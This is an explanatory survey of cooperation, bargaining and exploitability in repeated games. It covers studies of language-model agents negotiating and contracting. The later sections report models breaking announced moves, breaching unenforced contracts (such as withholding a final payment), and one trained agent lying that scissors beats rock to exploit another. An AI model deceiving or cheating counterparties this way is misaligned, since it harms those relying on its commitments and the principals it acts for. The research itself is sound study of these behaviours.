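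The three measures of exploitation give different results here than in the prisoner's dilemma. A player that always insists cannot be exploited, like a player that always defects in the dilemma. But always insisting can leave a player with nothing, whereas always defecting is safe. Accommodating is safer than insisting because it guarantees player 1 at least 2 and player 2 at least 1, provided the other side wants a deal, but it can be exploited. If we take the lottery as the cooperative agreement, player 1 can earn 4 instead of 3 by insisting against an accommodating partner.

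Repeating the game helps, but tit-for-tat works less well than before. Suppose the companies sign a contract every month, and an agent starts by accommodating, then copies the other player's last choice. If player 1 insists once against this agent, it gains 1 that month. The next month it accommodates while the agent insists, so it gets 2 instead of 3. Because that loss comes a month later, it is worth only δ, and player 1 comes out ahead whenever δ is below 1. The formula for safe forgiveness gives the same result. It limits q to at most 1 − 1/δ, which is negative, so tit-for-tat cannot deter an occasional demand even with no forgiveness.

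This happens because the lottery only averages the two contracts. An opponent that insists one month and gives way the next still averages 3, and it gets the better month first. Insisting for two months in response is enough to deter this if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires δ to be at least about 0.62. However, retaliating against an opponent that always insists lowers player 1's payoff from 2 to 0, whereas in the dilemma, retaliating against a constant defector raises TFT's payoff from 0 to 1.

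### A bound on robustness

In their paper's appendix, Stastny and colleagues try to show that some conflict between exploitability and robustness is unavoidable. They consider two pairs of policies, each of which is an equilibrium and achieves the best outcome under its own standard. They then ask how well player 1's policy from one pair can do against player 2's policy from the other.

Suppose player 1 uses its policy from the sum pair and player 2 uses its policy from the equality pair. Two inequalities follow from the definition of equilibrium:

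- Player 1 can average at most 2. If it earned more against player 2's equality policy, it could profitably switch to its sum policy when both were meant to follow equality, so the equality pair would not be an equilibrium.
- Player 2 can average at most 1. If it earned more against player 1's sum policy, it could profitably switch to its equality policy when both were meant to follow the sum.

Together these inequalities cap the payoffs at (2, 1). The players could reach this cap by signing each contract in a third of rounds and failing to agree in the remaining third. Player 1's policy would be more robust if it gave way more readily, but player 2 could then exploit it by holding out for equality and earning more than 1.

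The mixed equilibrium above yields a higher payoff than this cap. The two results are compatible because the cap applies only to policies that reliably reach the best outcome under their standard with a like-minded partner. An agent that insists only a third of the time doesn't reliably reach that outcome, so the cap doesn't apply to it.

The paper states a wider bound, which says that neither player can earn more than the lower of its payoffs under the two standards, whichever policies the players combine. In symbols,

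V₁ ≤ min(V₁ʷ, V₁ʷ′) and V₂ ≤ min(V₂ʷ, V₂ʷ′),

where V₁ and V₂ are the players' payoffs when their policies come from different pairs, and the superscripts w and w′ mark their payoffs under each standard. In the case above, this also gives (2, 1). But equilibrium implies only half of these inequalities. It limits what a player gains by changing its own policy, not what it gains when the other player changes.

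The difference matters when each player follows the standard that the other prefers. Equilibrium then caps the payoffs at only 4 and 2, while the paper's bound would still give 2 and 1. A simple example breaks the wider bound:

1. Player 1's equality policy chooses the second contract at first. If player 2 chooses the first contract in round one, player 1 switches to it permanently.
2. Player 2's equality policy always chooses the second contract.
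3. Both players' sum policies always choose the first contract.

Both pairs are equilibria. If player 2 departed from the equality pair by choosing the first contract, it would get 0 in that round and at most 1 from then on, instead of 2. Neither player gains by departing from the sum pair either, because the two would then choose different contracts.

Suppose player 1 follows its equality policy and player 2 follows its sum policy. They disagree in the first round, then sign the first contract in every later round. With δ = 0.9, and each round weighted by the chance of reaching it, player 1 averages 3.6 and player 2 averages 0.9. Player 1 gets far more than the 2 that the wider bound allows. Both players still do worse than if they had signed the first contract from the start, so the example meets the paper's condition that mixing the policies must be inefficient.

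Despite the error, the tradeoff still holds when principals each favour their own side, which is probably the more common case in commercial negotiations. But the error means that two agents can be unexploitable and still cooperate well if each follows the standard that benefits the other.

The appendix also shows that the players can do much worse than the cap. In a repeated game, each policy could follow its own standard until the other player departs from it, then switch permanently to the action that most limits the other player's payoff. Player 1 would choose the first contract, which limits player 2 to 1, and player 2 would choose the second, which limits player 1 to 2. When both do this, they get nothing for the rest of the game. Each would make the same choice if it were insisting on its preferred contract, so its partner cannot tell from its moves whether it is punishing or being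 greedy.

### Conceding part of the time

An agent can give way some of the time, rather than always or never. Suppose player 2 finds out that player 1 is insisting on the first contract, and then accepts it with probability a. Player 1 averages 4a by insisting, compared with 3 from the lottery.

| Chance that player 2 gives way | Player 1's average from insisting | Player 2's average | Player 1's gain over the lottery |
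|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | None |
| 50% | 2 | 0.5 | None |
| 75% | 3 | 0.75 | None |
| 90% | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The 75% limit works like the limit on forgiveness in the prisoner's dilemma. Below it, a self-interested opponent does better by accepting the lottery than by insisting. If the opponent insists anyway, the two agents still reach a deal most of the time. As with generous tit-for-tat, a designer should stay somewhat below the limit.

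However, the limit on how often player 2 should give way depends on what it considers fair. If it believes that player 1 deserves only 2, it should give way at most half the time. Giving way only some of the time therefore reduces the damage from a disagreement about fairness, but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

### Making breakdown less costly

The principals could instead try to make a failed negotiation less harmful. For example, they could agree that if both agents insist, the companies will sign a smaller contract worth 1 to player 1 and 0.5 to player 2. This improves the worst outcome for both players but also makes insisting less risky, so in the new mixed equilibrium each agent insists half the time instead of a third of the time. The average payoffs fall from 2.67 and 1.33 to 2.5 and 1.25.

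A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem. This is a change that leaves every player at least as well off as before, however the original game would have turned out. Here, the agents would have to keep insisting with probability 1/3, as if breakdown still gave them nothing, and use the smaller contract only when both had insisted. The average payoffs would then rise to about 2.78 and 1.39.

For this to work, the companies would have to trust each other's agents to ignore the fallback when deciding whether to insist, though they would not have to agree on what is fair. An agent that kept learning would tend to insist more often once breakdown became less damaging. Each company would therefore need some way to check the policy of the other's agent or keep it from changing.

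### When payoffs are private

So far, both players have known what each contract is worth to the other, as amTFT requires. If payoffs are private, an agent can misrepresent them to exploit whichever standard its partner uses:

- **Nash product:** if player 2 claims that the first contract is worth nothing to it, the recommendation moves from the lottery to the second contract. Player 2's true payoff rises from 1.5 to 2.
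- **Equality:** if player 1 claims that the second contract is worth only 0.5 to it, the best result for the worse-off player appears to be a lottery with a one-third chance of the first contract. Player 1's true average rises from 2 to 2.67.
- **Largest sum:** if player 2 claims that the second contract is worth 4 to it, that contract appears to have the larger total. Player 2 gets 2 instead of 1.

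Agreeing on a standard in advance would therefore not be enough. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to deliberate together about which principles to use, but such agents could still have reason to lie about the facts they apply those principles to.

Partial concession also does more harm when players have private information. Suppose player 2 refuses the first contract because it has a better offer elsewhere, but player 1 cannot tell whether this is true. If player 1 always gives way, a player 2 with no other offer can make the same claim and earn 2 instead of the 1.5 it would get from the lottery. To make bluffing unprofitable, player 1 must give way at most 75% of the time. An honest player 2 then loses at least a quarter of the deals that both companies would have preferred to no deal.

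## What language-model agents do in repeated dilemmas and negotiations

Language models can negotiate in ordinary language, so they can explain why they are refusing an offer, and they can also bluff. Because they learn from human writing, which includes many negotiations and the literature on tit-for-tat (TFT), they have habits of cooperating or defecting in a game before anyone trains them on it. These habits differ widely between models, and further training can remove or reshape them.

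### Training a model to reciprocate

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on three ten-round games. One was the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. They called the moves A and B so that the model could not simply recall what it had read about the game.

In Split No-Comm, two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both agents know all the values. Each agent states how many of each kind it wants, and if the claims on one kind exceed ten, the agents share those items in proportion to their claims. In Trust-and-Split, they divide ten coins. Each agent holds a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and each coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sends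 one message before the claims are made, so it can lie about its hand, but both hands become public after the round.

Cooperating in these games means leaving the items to whoever values them more. If an agent always claims all the coins in Trust-and-Split, it gains an average of 2.5 points a round and its partner loses an average of 25. The game is therefore equivalent to a donation game in which b is ten times c, a much milder dilemma than the standard one. In Split No-Comm, b is about four times c. Neither game is a bargaining problem in the sense used earlier, because each agent is equally likely to value the items more, so over many rounds the division with the highest total is also the most equal one. Talks also cannot break down, since two agents that both claim everything get half each.

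Piche and colleagues first tried ordinary multi-agent training. Each agent played copies of itself, and training made a move more likely if it led to a higher return for that agent than it got in comparable games. All the models they trained, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, became greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins.

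They then used Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method that earlier researchers had developed for small networks. It adjusts how strongly training reinforces each move. The credit for a move is

A₁ + βγA₂S,

where A₁ is how much better than average the move turned out for the agent, A₂ is the same for its partner, S is a discounted sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the effect. Suppose a move costs the agent 1 and helps its partner by 3, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. If the agent has been doing well, with S = 2, the credit is −1 + 0.45 × 3 × 2 = 1.7, so the move becomes more likely. If it has been doing badly, with S = −2, the credit is −3.7. The agent thus learns to help its partner when things have gone well and to withhold help when they have not. Training requires access to the partner's advantages, but the finished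 agent plays without them.

The table shows average payoffs per round for the Qwen agents of November 2025, over eight training runs with 256 games each. In Split No-Comm, the cooperator and the defector follow fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, both are models trained by Piche and colleagues, the cooperator to maximise the sum of payoffs and the defector to maximise its own payoff.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
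|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment with its own copy | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Defector with its own copy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

A defector earns much less against an Advantage Alignment agent than a copy of the agent does, so opponents have little reason to defect. The agents are also fairly safe against defectors, earning only 1.3 points a round less in Trust-and-Split than if they defected themselves. They take advantage of unconditional cooperators, as win-stay lose-shift does. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperate with their copies and lose only the opening round to a defector.

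The average for each splitting game includes two runs, out of eight, that ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 46 out of a possible 50. Three runs with another model, Olmo3 7B Instruct, broke down into malformed output. Agents also played only with partners from the same training run, so the table does not show whether separately trained agents would cooperate with each other.

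Half of the training games were against older copies of the agent. Without these games, agents in Split No-Comm became greedy. But the older copies were not enough by themselves, since every run with β set to zero ended in greedy play. Weis and colleagues got cooperation from ordinary training against varied opponents, but their opponents were much more varied than past versions of one agent.

Prompting a model to reciprocate takes much less effort than training it to. Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and defined cooperation and defection for each game. The model behaved much like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma but did not achieve robust cooperation in either splitting game.

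They also trained new agents to exploit agents that were already trained. Against GPT-OSS-120B with low reasoning effort, a Qwen agent began to profit after about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split. One of its tricks was to claim that scissors beat rock, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted. Another agent learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, though the researchers ran that test only once. On average over eight runs, agents trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate instead.

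This is better evidence than a score against fixed defectors, but the new agents used ordinary training and may have missed subtler exploits. For instance, with exactly ten rounds, the best response to a reciprocator should include defecting in the last round. In Trust-and-Split, that would gain about 2.5 points out of 500, which would be hard to see in average rewards.

### Models without special training

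*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. In prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, cooperation ranged from 1.5% of moves for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These two rates are not strictly comparable because GPT-5 Nano and 15 other models played each other as well as fixed strategies, while Opus 4.6 and eight other frontier models played only fixed strategies, once per pairing.

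How the models responded to their opponents is more informative. Affonso measured how often each model cooperated after its opponent cooperated (p in a reactive strategy) and after its opponent defected (q). The last column shows how often two players with exactly these values would cooperate in a very long game, which is q/(1 − p + q).

| Model (April 2026) | p | q | p − q | Long-run cooperation with a copy |
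|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.928 | 0.045 | 0.88 | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.836 | 0.003 | 0.83 | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.722 | 0.015 | 0.71 | 5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.143 | 0.222 | −0.08 | 21% |

Most of these models forgive far less than they safely could. Opus 4.6 comes close to TFT, but it sometimes defects after cooperation and rarely forgives. Two copies that kept to these rates would each cooperate in only about 38% of rounds in a long game, compared with 81% if they forgave 30% of defections (q = 0.3). These are rough estimates because the models' responses also depend on the round and the opponent. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after being cheated, which rewards an opponent for defecting.

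A new version of a model may cooperate much more or less than its predecessor. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. A company that tested its purchasing agent with one model would therefore need to test it again after an upgrade.

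### When punishment becomes unlikely or impossible

Older models already differed in how they responded to the length of a game. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) put models from Google and OpenAI into populations of 24 players alongside ten classic strategies. After each of five sets of matches, higher-scoring strategies took places in the population from lower-scoring ones. The models knew how likely a match was to end after each round.

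| Chance of ending (δ) | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (0.9) | 85% | 88% |
| 25% (0.75) | 77% | 87% |
| 75% (0.25) | 2% | 96% |

When δ was 0.25, even grim trigger could not have made cooperation worthwhile, and GPT-4o mini's tendency to cooperate lowered its score. GPT-4o mini died out, while Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with 16 of the 24 places and suspicious tit-for-tat with the other eight. The two models' average scores over the whole tournament, 2.17 for GPT-4o mini and 2.21 for Gemini, are misleadingly close because GPT-4o mini played only in the early phases, when there were still cooperators to earn points from.

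Both models maintained their numbers in longer matches. When the researchers kept adding a player that moved at random, generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) with q = 0.1 grew from two players to four, while TFT stayed at two. But the researchers ran each tournament only once, so small differences like this one may be due to chance.

Affonso's models knew that most games lasted exactly ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of opening rounds and in more than 54% of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in almost every opening round and in 57% of tenth rounds, compared with 10–20% in the tenth round for people in similar experiments. Claude's decline does not show that it planned to defect at the end, because some of its opponents were defectors and it could have started retaliating against them in earlier rounds.

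Affonso interprets cooperation in the last round as a sign that the model values cooperation for its own sake, but allows that it may simply not reason backwards from the end. Either way, the model is safer for a partner to deal with, and easier to exploit, when the deal is about to expire.

### Strategies that models write as code

A model can write a complete strategy in advance instead of choosing each move. A company could inspect such a strategy before deploying it, as Axelrod's entrants could inspect their programs. Willis and colleagues (2025) tested having models write strategies with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models.

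Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma in plain language, then turned them into Python programs. Twelve agents, each with one of the three attitudes, played 1,000-round matches, and each agent used strategies drawn from the set for its attitude. High-scoring agents tended to replace others until only one attitude was left. The table shows how often aggression was the one left when the model was asked directly for a strategy. If payoffs made no difference, aggression would be left 33% of the time when the three attitudes started with equal numbers, and 67% of the time when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive.

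| Model that wrote the strategies | Equal start | Equal start, 10% errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2026) | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (2026) | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2025) | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
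| GPT-4o (2025) | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |

Without errors, selection strongly favoured the cooperative and neutral strategies, even when they began as a minority. Errors removed most of this advantage for the newer models. An aggressive majority then won more than half the time, though still slightly less often than it would have by chance. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that strategies like TFT depend on clear signals of cooperation, which fits with how errors harm pairs of TFT players. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed to lose less to errors than its predecessor on average across three prompt styles, but the difference was not statistically significant.

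Wording the request to disguise the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, also made Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies much more successful. From an equal start without errors, they won 24% of the time instead of 2%. With an aggressive majority and errors, they won 77% of the time, the highest figure in the experiment.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies, the aggressive ones won 23% of the time from an equal start and 59% from an aggressive majority in games without errors. Zúñiga Bolívar warns that refining strategies this way could make aggression more likely in deployed systems. But the rewritten strategies were also much less aggressive. Their average payoff against one another rose from 1.00, the payoff from constant mutual defection, to 2.43. They seem to have won more often partly because they had learned to cooperate, so a win for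 strategies labelled aggressive does not necessarily mean that cooperation has collapsed.

These results apply to one set of strategies per model. Each model translated its own strategies into code, so the differences between models may partly reflect programming ability. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that newer models made outcomes worse for the whole population in later work by Willis and colleagues, which used hundreds of agents and a different selection process.

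### Mediators and enforceable contracts

Principals can use other mechanisms besides reciprocity to support cooperation. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared reciprocity with some of these in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. They told six models to maximise their own points: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. In single games with no added mechanism, all of them except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

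Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, they changed partners every round but could see the new partner's record. A mediator played for any player that delegated its move, following a plan that everyone could read in advance. For example, the mediator could cooperate if both players delegated and defect if only one did. A contract attached payments to particular moves. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, where T, R, P and S were 3, 2, 1 and 0, a contract might require any player that defected to pay 2 points to the other player. Cooperating would then earn 2 points whatever the other player did, and defecting would earn 1.

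The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. The next table shows payoffs averaged over the four games in April 2026, on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. The right-hand column shows the payoffs after a simulation in which users switched to the models that earned more.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After users switch to better-scoring models |
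|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediators did best in the mixed population, but repetition did almost as well once weaker models had become rare. This is encouraging for conditional cooperation because repetition needs no outside enforcement. However, the simulated users could choose among only six existing models, none of which had been trained to exploit the others.

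Reciprocity worked much less well when partners changed. Under the reputation mechanisms, models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. More information about past partners also lowered the models' payoffs. In theory, all the mechanisms can support full cooperation, though the simpler form of reputation does so only under a weaker notion of equilibrium. The differences therefore come mainly from how the models used the mechanisms.

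### Contracts that nobody enforces

Many real agreements take months to carry out and are costly to enforce. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol as customers and suppliers in a simulated catering business. The agents negotiated a contract in ordinary language, then alternated between payments and deliveries for 11 weeks, with nothing forcing them to honor the contract.

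The agents reached a contract in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts left one party worse off than no deal. In a setting with highly unpredictable prices and deliveries, only three of the nine pairings of models reached mutually beneficial contracts on average. A simple negotiator that lowered its demands as the deadline approached, like the time-based tactics of the 1990s, did better. Training agents to reach a deal on any terms would not solve this problem, because these agents already agreed too readily.

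To test how the models carried out contracts, the researchers used a benchmark called the rational conditional complier. It fulfils the contract as profitably as it can as long as the other side also complies. After it observes a breach, it switches to the best response to an exploiter, which here is to stop dealing with the other side. This makes it the contractual equivalent of grim trigger.

All three models often cheated this partner, even though they had strong reasons to expect retaliation if any weeks remained. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol breached without provocation in 90% of games, usually by withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived. It earned 366 points, compared with 344 for a conditional complier in the same role. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 breached in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%, compared with 3% for the conditional complier.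 The models were no more reliable when the contracts were easier to fulfil.

Conditional compliance failed to prevent the missing payment because the supplier had nothing left to withhold after the final delivery. A designer could reduce the temptation not to pay by making the last payment small or requiring it before the last delivery, although the supplier would then have more reason to cheat. When the researchers prohibited unprovoked breaches or told the agents they would deal with each other again, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The agents also earned less, so a principal interested only in the current contract might prefer to omit these instructions.

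A contract can also include forgiveness, for example by letting a supplier make up a missed delivery the following week or by reducing the next payment instead of ending the deal. The models did not add such clauses unless a prompt encouraged it, and even then the clauses did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil.

### Announcements and what follows them

Some methods for sustaining cooperation depend on honest announcements. Learning tit-for-tat, for example, avoids retaliation between its copies by announcing when it is punishing. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do what they announce. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then made its actual move.

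In groups of a single model, the share of broken announcements depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, where a group splits a restaurant bill equally and each member is tempted to order something expensive, but 15% in a game where the lowest effort determines everyone's reward. Across the games, Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 62%, and Llama 4 Maverick from 10% to 99%. In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaks already appeared in the agent's private plan.

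Agents sometimes broke their announcements by cooperating. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick agents announced that they would order the expensive meal but ordered the cheap one, earning 2.99 points each. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often but ordered the expensive meal, earning 2.00 points each. A detector that treated every false announcement as a defection would therefore have punished cooperators.

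Agents sometimes became more honest with experience. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma but only 6% in the second. But in groups that mixed models, some agents treated announcements as commitments while others ignored them. This created payoff gaps in the first round that remained after ten rounds.

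## How robustness is tested and when tournament results carry over

Language models behaved differently in mixed groups than in groups of a single model. An agent's test score only describes how it did with the partners and rules in that test, so a good score may not carry over to others. Researchers have several ways to check whether a result holds more widely, and each can miss something that another would catch.

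### Partners the agent has not met

In a cross-play test, a developer trains several groups of agents from different random starting points, freezes their policies and pairs agents from different groups. Agents that score much lower with these new partners than with their training partners have learned behavior that works only within their own group.

A good cross-play score is weaker evidence because all the agents come from the same training method and may share assumptions that another company's agents would not. Unconditional cooperators would also get a perfect score with each other, so cross-play can't show whether an agent is exploitable.

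Melting Pot, the suite of games described earlier, tests agents (the focal population) alongside ready-made partners (the background population). Developers can train their agents in the game for as long as they like, but the agents never meet the background population before the test and don't learn during it. Their score is the average reward per focal agent. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* points out that agents trained only with each other will do well if their training happened to include behaviour like that of the background population.

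The background partners' rewards don't count towards an agent's score, so the agent can raise its score by exploiting them. A high score shows that the agent copes with strangers, but developers also have to look at the partners' rewards before calling it cooperative. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, test how well language-model agents, including entries to a contest, cope with strangers. Concordia is a framework for simulating social situations in text.

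### Searching for a way to exploit an agent

To test exploitability, a developer freezes the agent and trains a new one against it to maximise the new agent's own payoff. Any payoff the new agent earns beyond what it would get from steady cooperation is a lower bound on the frozen agent's exploitability. To test safety, the developer instead trains the new agent to minimise the frozen agent's payoff.

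An opponent can exploit tit-for-two-tats by defecting every other round. A search that tries only constant cooperation and constant defection misses this opponent, so the strategy looks unexploitable.

A developer can check the search by planting a known weakness in a copy of the agent, for example by making it ignore every tenth defection. If the search misses the planted weakness, its failure to exploit the original agent is only weak evidence that the agent is robust. Repeating the search with different learning methods and starting points also helps, as does giving the new agent enough memory to detect patterns that unfold over many rounds.

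In small games, a computer can calculate the best response to a policy exactly, without a search. If the policy responds only to the last round and each player has 15 possible moves, the policy can face only 225 situations, so the computer can work out the value of each move in each one. Networks that respond to the whole history face far too many situations for this.

### Forcing one defection

Another test measures how agents respond to a defection. The developer lets two frozen agents settle into a pattern, forces one to defect for a single round, then lets both continue as normal. The developer records whether the partner retaliates, how long cooperation takes to return, and whether the defector ends up with less than if it had cooperated throughout.

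The last measurement matters most, but it covers only one deviation. Tit-for-two-tats fails this test because it ignores a single defection, but an agent that passes could still be vulnerable to an opponent that defects in some other pattern. A useful control is to force a different but harmless move. An agent that responds to this move as it does to a defection is probably reacting to surprise rather than to harm.

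Forced defections also help researchers identify which strategy an agent has learned. When two agents always cooperate, tit-for-tat (TFT) and unconditional cooperation look identical. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of Q-learners on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, let each pair play 50 rounds and forced one agent to deviate three times. They then identified the learned strategies using a method that economists had developed for experiments with people.

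The method starts with a list of candidate strategies, 25 in this case. It assumes that each player follows one of them but makes a mistake with some small probability, then finds the mix of strategies that makes the observed moves most likely. If the mistake rate is 5%, for example, retaliation after a forced defection is 19 times as likely under TFT as under unconditional cooperation. The method can only find strategies on its list. For agents that remembered one round, Kasberger and colleagues could also read the strategies directly from the learned values, and the two approaches gave nearly the same results.

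The agents mostly learned strategies unlike those people use. In the settings most favourable to cooperation, roughly 5–15% of agents with one round of memory learned a strategy from the TFT family, and hardly any learned grim trigger. Among people playing the same games, the two families together accounted for 83–95%. Many agents learned constant defection or, especially after more exploration, win-stay lose-shift.

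Another common strategy cooperates only after both players have defected. Two agents using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time. But the strategy never rewards cooperation. In one of the games, the payoff was 48 for mutual cooperation, 25 for mutual defection and 50 for defecting against a cooperator. Two agents using this strategy average 36.5 each, while an opponent that always defects against it averages 37.5. A developer who looked only at the cooperation rate would have missed this advantage to defecting.

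### From a payoff table to a population

Cross-play results also show which policies would spread if users switched to whatever earned more. The table below gives long-run average payoffs for three policies in the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs and no errors. The policies are generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) with q = 0.2, tit-for-two-tats, and an "alternator" that defects in odd rounds and cooperates in even ones, as an agent trained to exploit tit-for-two-tats might. Each row gives the payoffs of the policy on the left.

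| Policy | Against GTFT | Against tit-for-two-tats | Against the alternator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTFT, q = 0.2 | 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.77 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.50 |
| Alternator | 2.8 | 4 | 2 | 2.93 |

A strategy's exploitability is estimated from the most that any opponent earned against it, which is the highest entry in its column. No opponent earned more than 3 against GTFT or the alternator, so the estimated exploitability of both is zero. The alternator earned 4 against tit-for-two-tats, whose exploitability is therefore at least 1.

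A policy looks safe if the lowest payoff in its row is at least the 1 point a round it could have guaranteed itself. However, a payoff table reveals a weakness only if some policy in the table exploits it. All three policies look safe here only because the table has no constant defector. Against one, GTFT averages 0.8, tit-for-two-tats 1 and the alternator 0.5.

The alternator has the highest average, so it would win a tournament among these three. A population would select something else. In replicator dynamics, the standard model of a very large population, a policy's share x changes at the rate

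x × (the policy's average payoff − the population's average payoff).

If the alternator, tit-for-two-tats and GTFT each start with a third of the population, the alternator first grows to about 45% by exploiting tit-for-two-tats. Once tit-for-two-tats is scarce, the alternator earns less than GTFT and declines. The population ends up about 99% GTFT and 1% tit-for-two-tats. Alternators could return only if tit-for-two-tats drifted above a sixth of the population.

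Chance also matters in a small population. The Moran process models this by repeatedly copying one agent, with higher payoffs making an agent more likely to be chosen, and replacing a random agent with the copy. Which policy does better can depend on the number of agents, as it does for extortionate and generous strategies. With two agents, the alternator earns 2.8 and GTFT 2.3, but with five or more, GTFT earns more at every possible mix. An agent that does well in a duopoly could therefore die out in a larger market.

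When payoffs come from simulated matches, researchers call this approach empirical game-theoretic analysis. It needs enough matches, because a table based on a few short ones could wrongly show that exploiting GTFT scores better than cooperating with it. In a single ten-round match, the alternator has about a one-in-four chance of averaging more than 3 against GTFT, because GTFT sometimes forgives more than usual. The method also treats each policy as fixed, so researchers need to add new exploiters to the table and repeat the analysis.

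### Pricing algorithms under the same tests

Economists have applied several of these tests to algorithms that set prices. Two competing firms cooperate, at their customers' expense, by keeping prices high, and a firm defects by undercutting the other. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues reported that pairs of Q-learning agents learned to charge high prices. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to their earlier prices. The researchers interpreted this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment.

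To test this interpretation, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*) trained 1,024 pairs in nearly the same setting and then froze them. In the table, 0% is the price that self-interested firms would charge in a single round and 100% is the price that maximises their joint profit.

| Test on the frozen agents | Result |
|---|---|
| Play with the training partner | Prices at 67% |
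| Play with an agent from another pair | Prices at 13% |
| Force one agent to cut its price | Rival's price falls in 1,013 pairs; 1,006 pairs return to their earlier pattern |
| Force one agent to raise its price to the joint-profit level | Rival's price falls in 960 pairs |
| Calculate the profit from a one-period price cut | Unprofitable in 92% of pairs |
| Calculate the exact best response | Increases profit by 17.5% on average |

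The agents reacted to a rival's price increase in the same way as to the forced price cut, so their response to the cut looks like reciprocity but is not enough to show it. In 914 pairs, the agents reached the same final pattern of prices from every possible starting point, so they would have returned to it after any disturbance. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) had raised a similar doubt about what a return to earlier prices can show.

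Lopes de Moraes and De Losso concede that a punishment scheme may respond to any departure from the agreed price, including an increase, so the best-response result is stronger evidence. In all but one pair, at least one agent could have earned more by departing from its learned policy. The agents kept prices high because neither had found the profitable deviation during training, and a rival that searched harder could find it.

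*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) still follows the original interpretation, treating the learned policies as implicit punishment schemes and citing the evidence from Calvano and colleagues. It proposes to prevent collusion by removing the punishments, which may not lower prices if there are no effective punishments to begin with.

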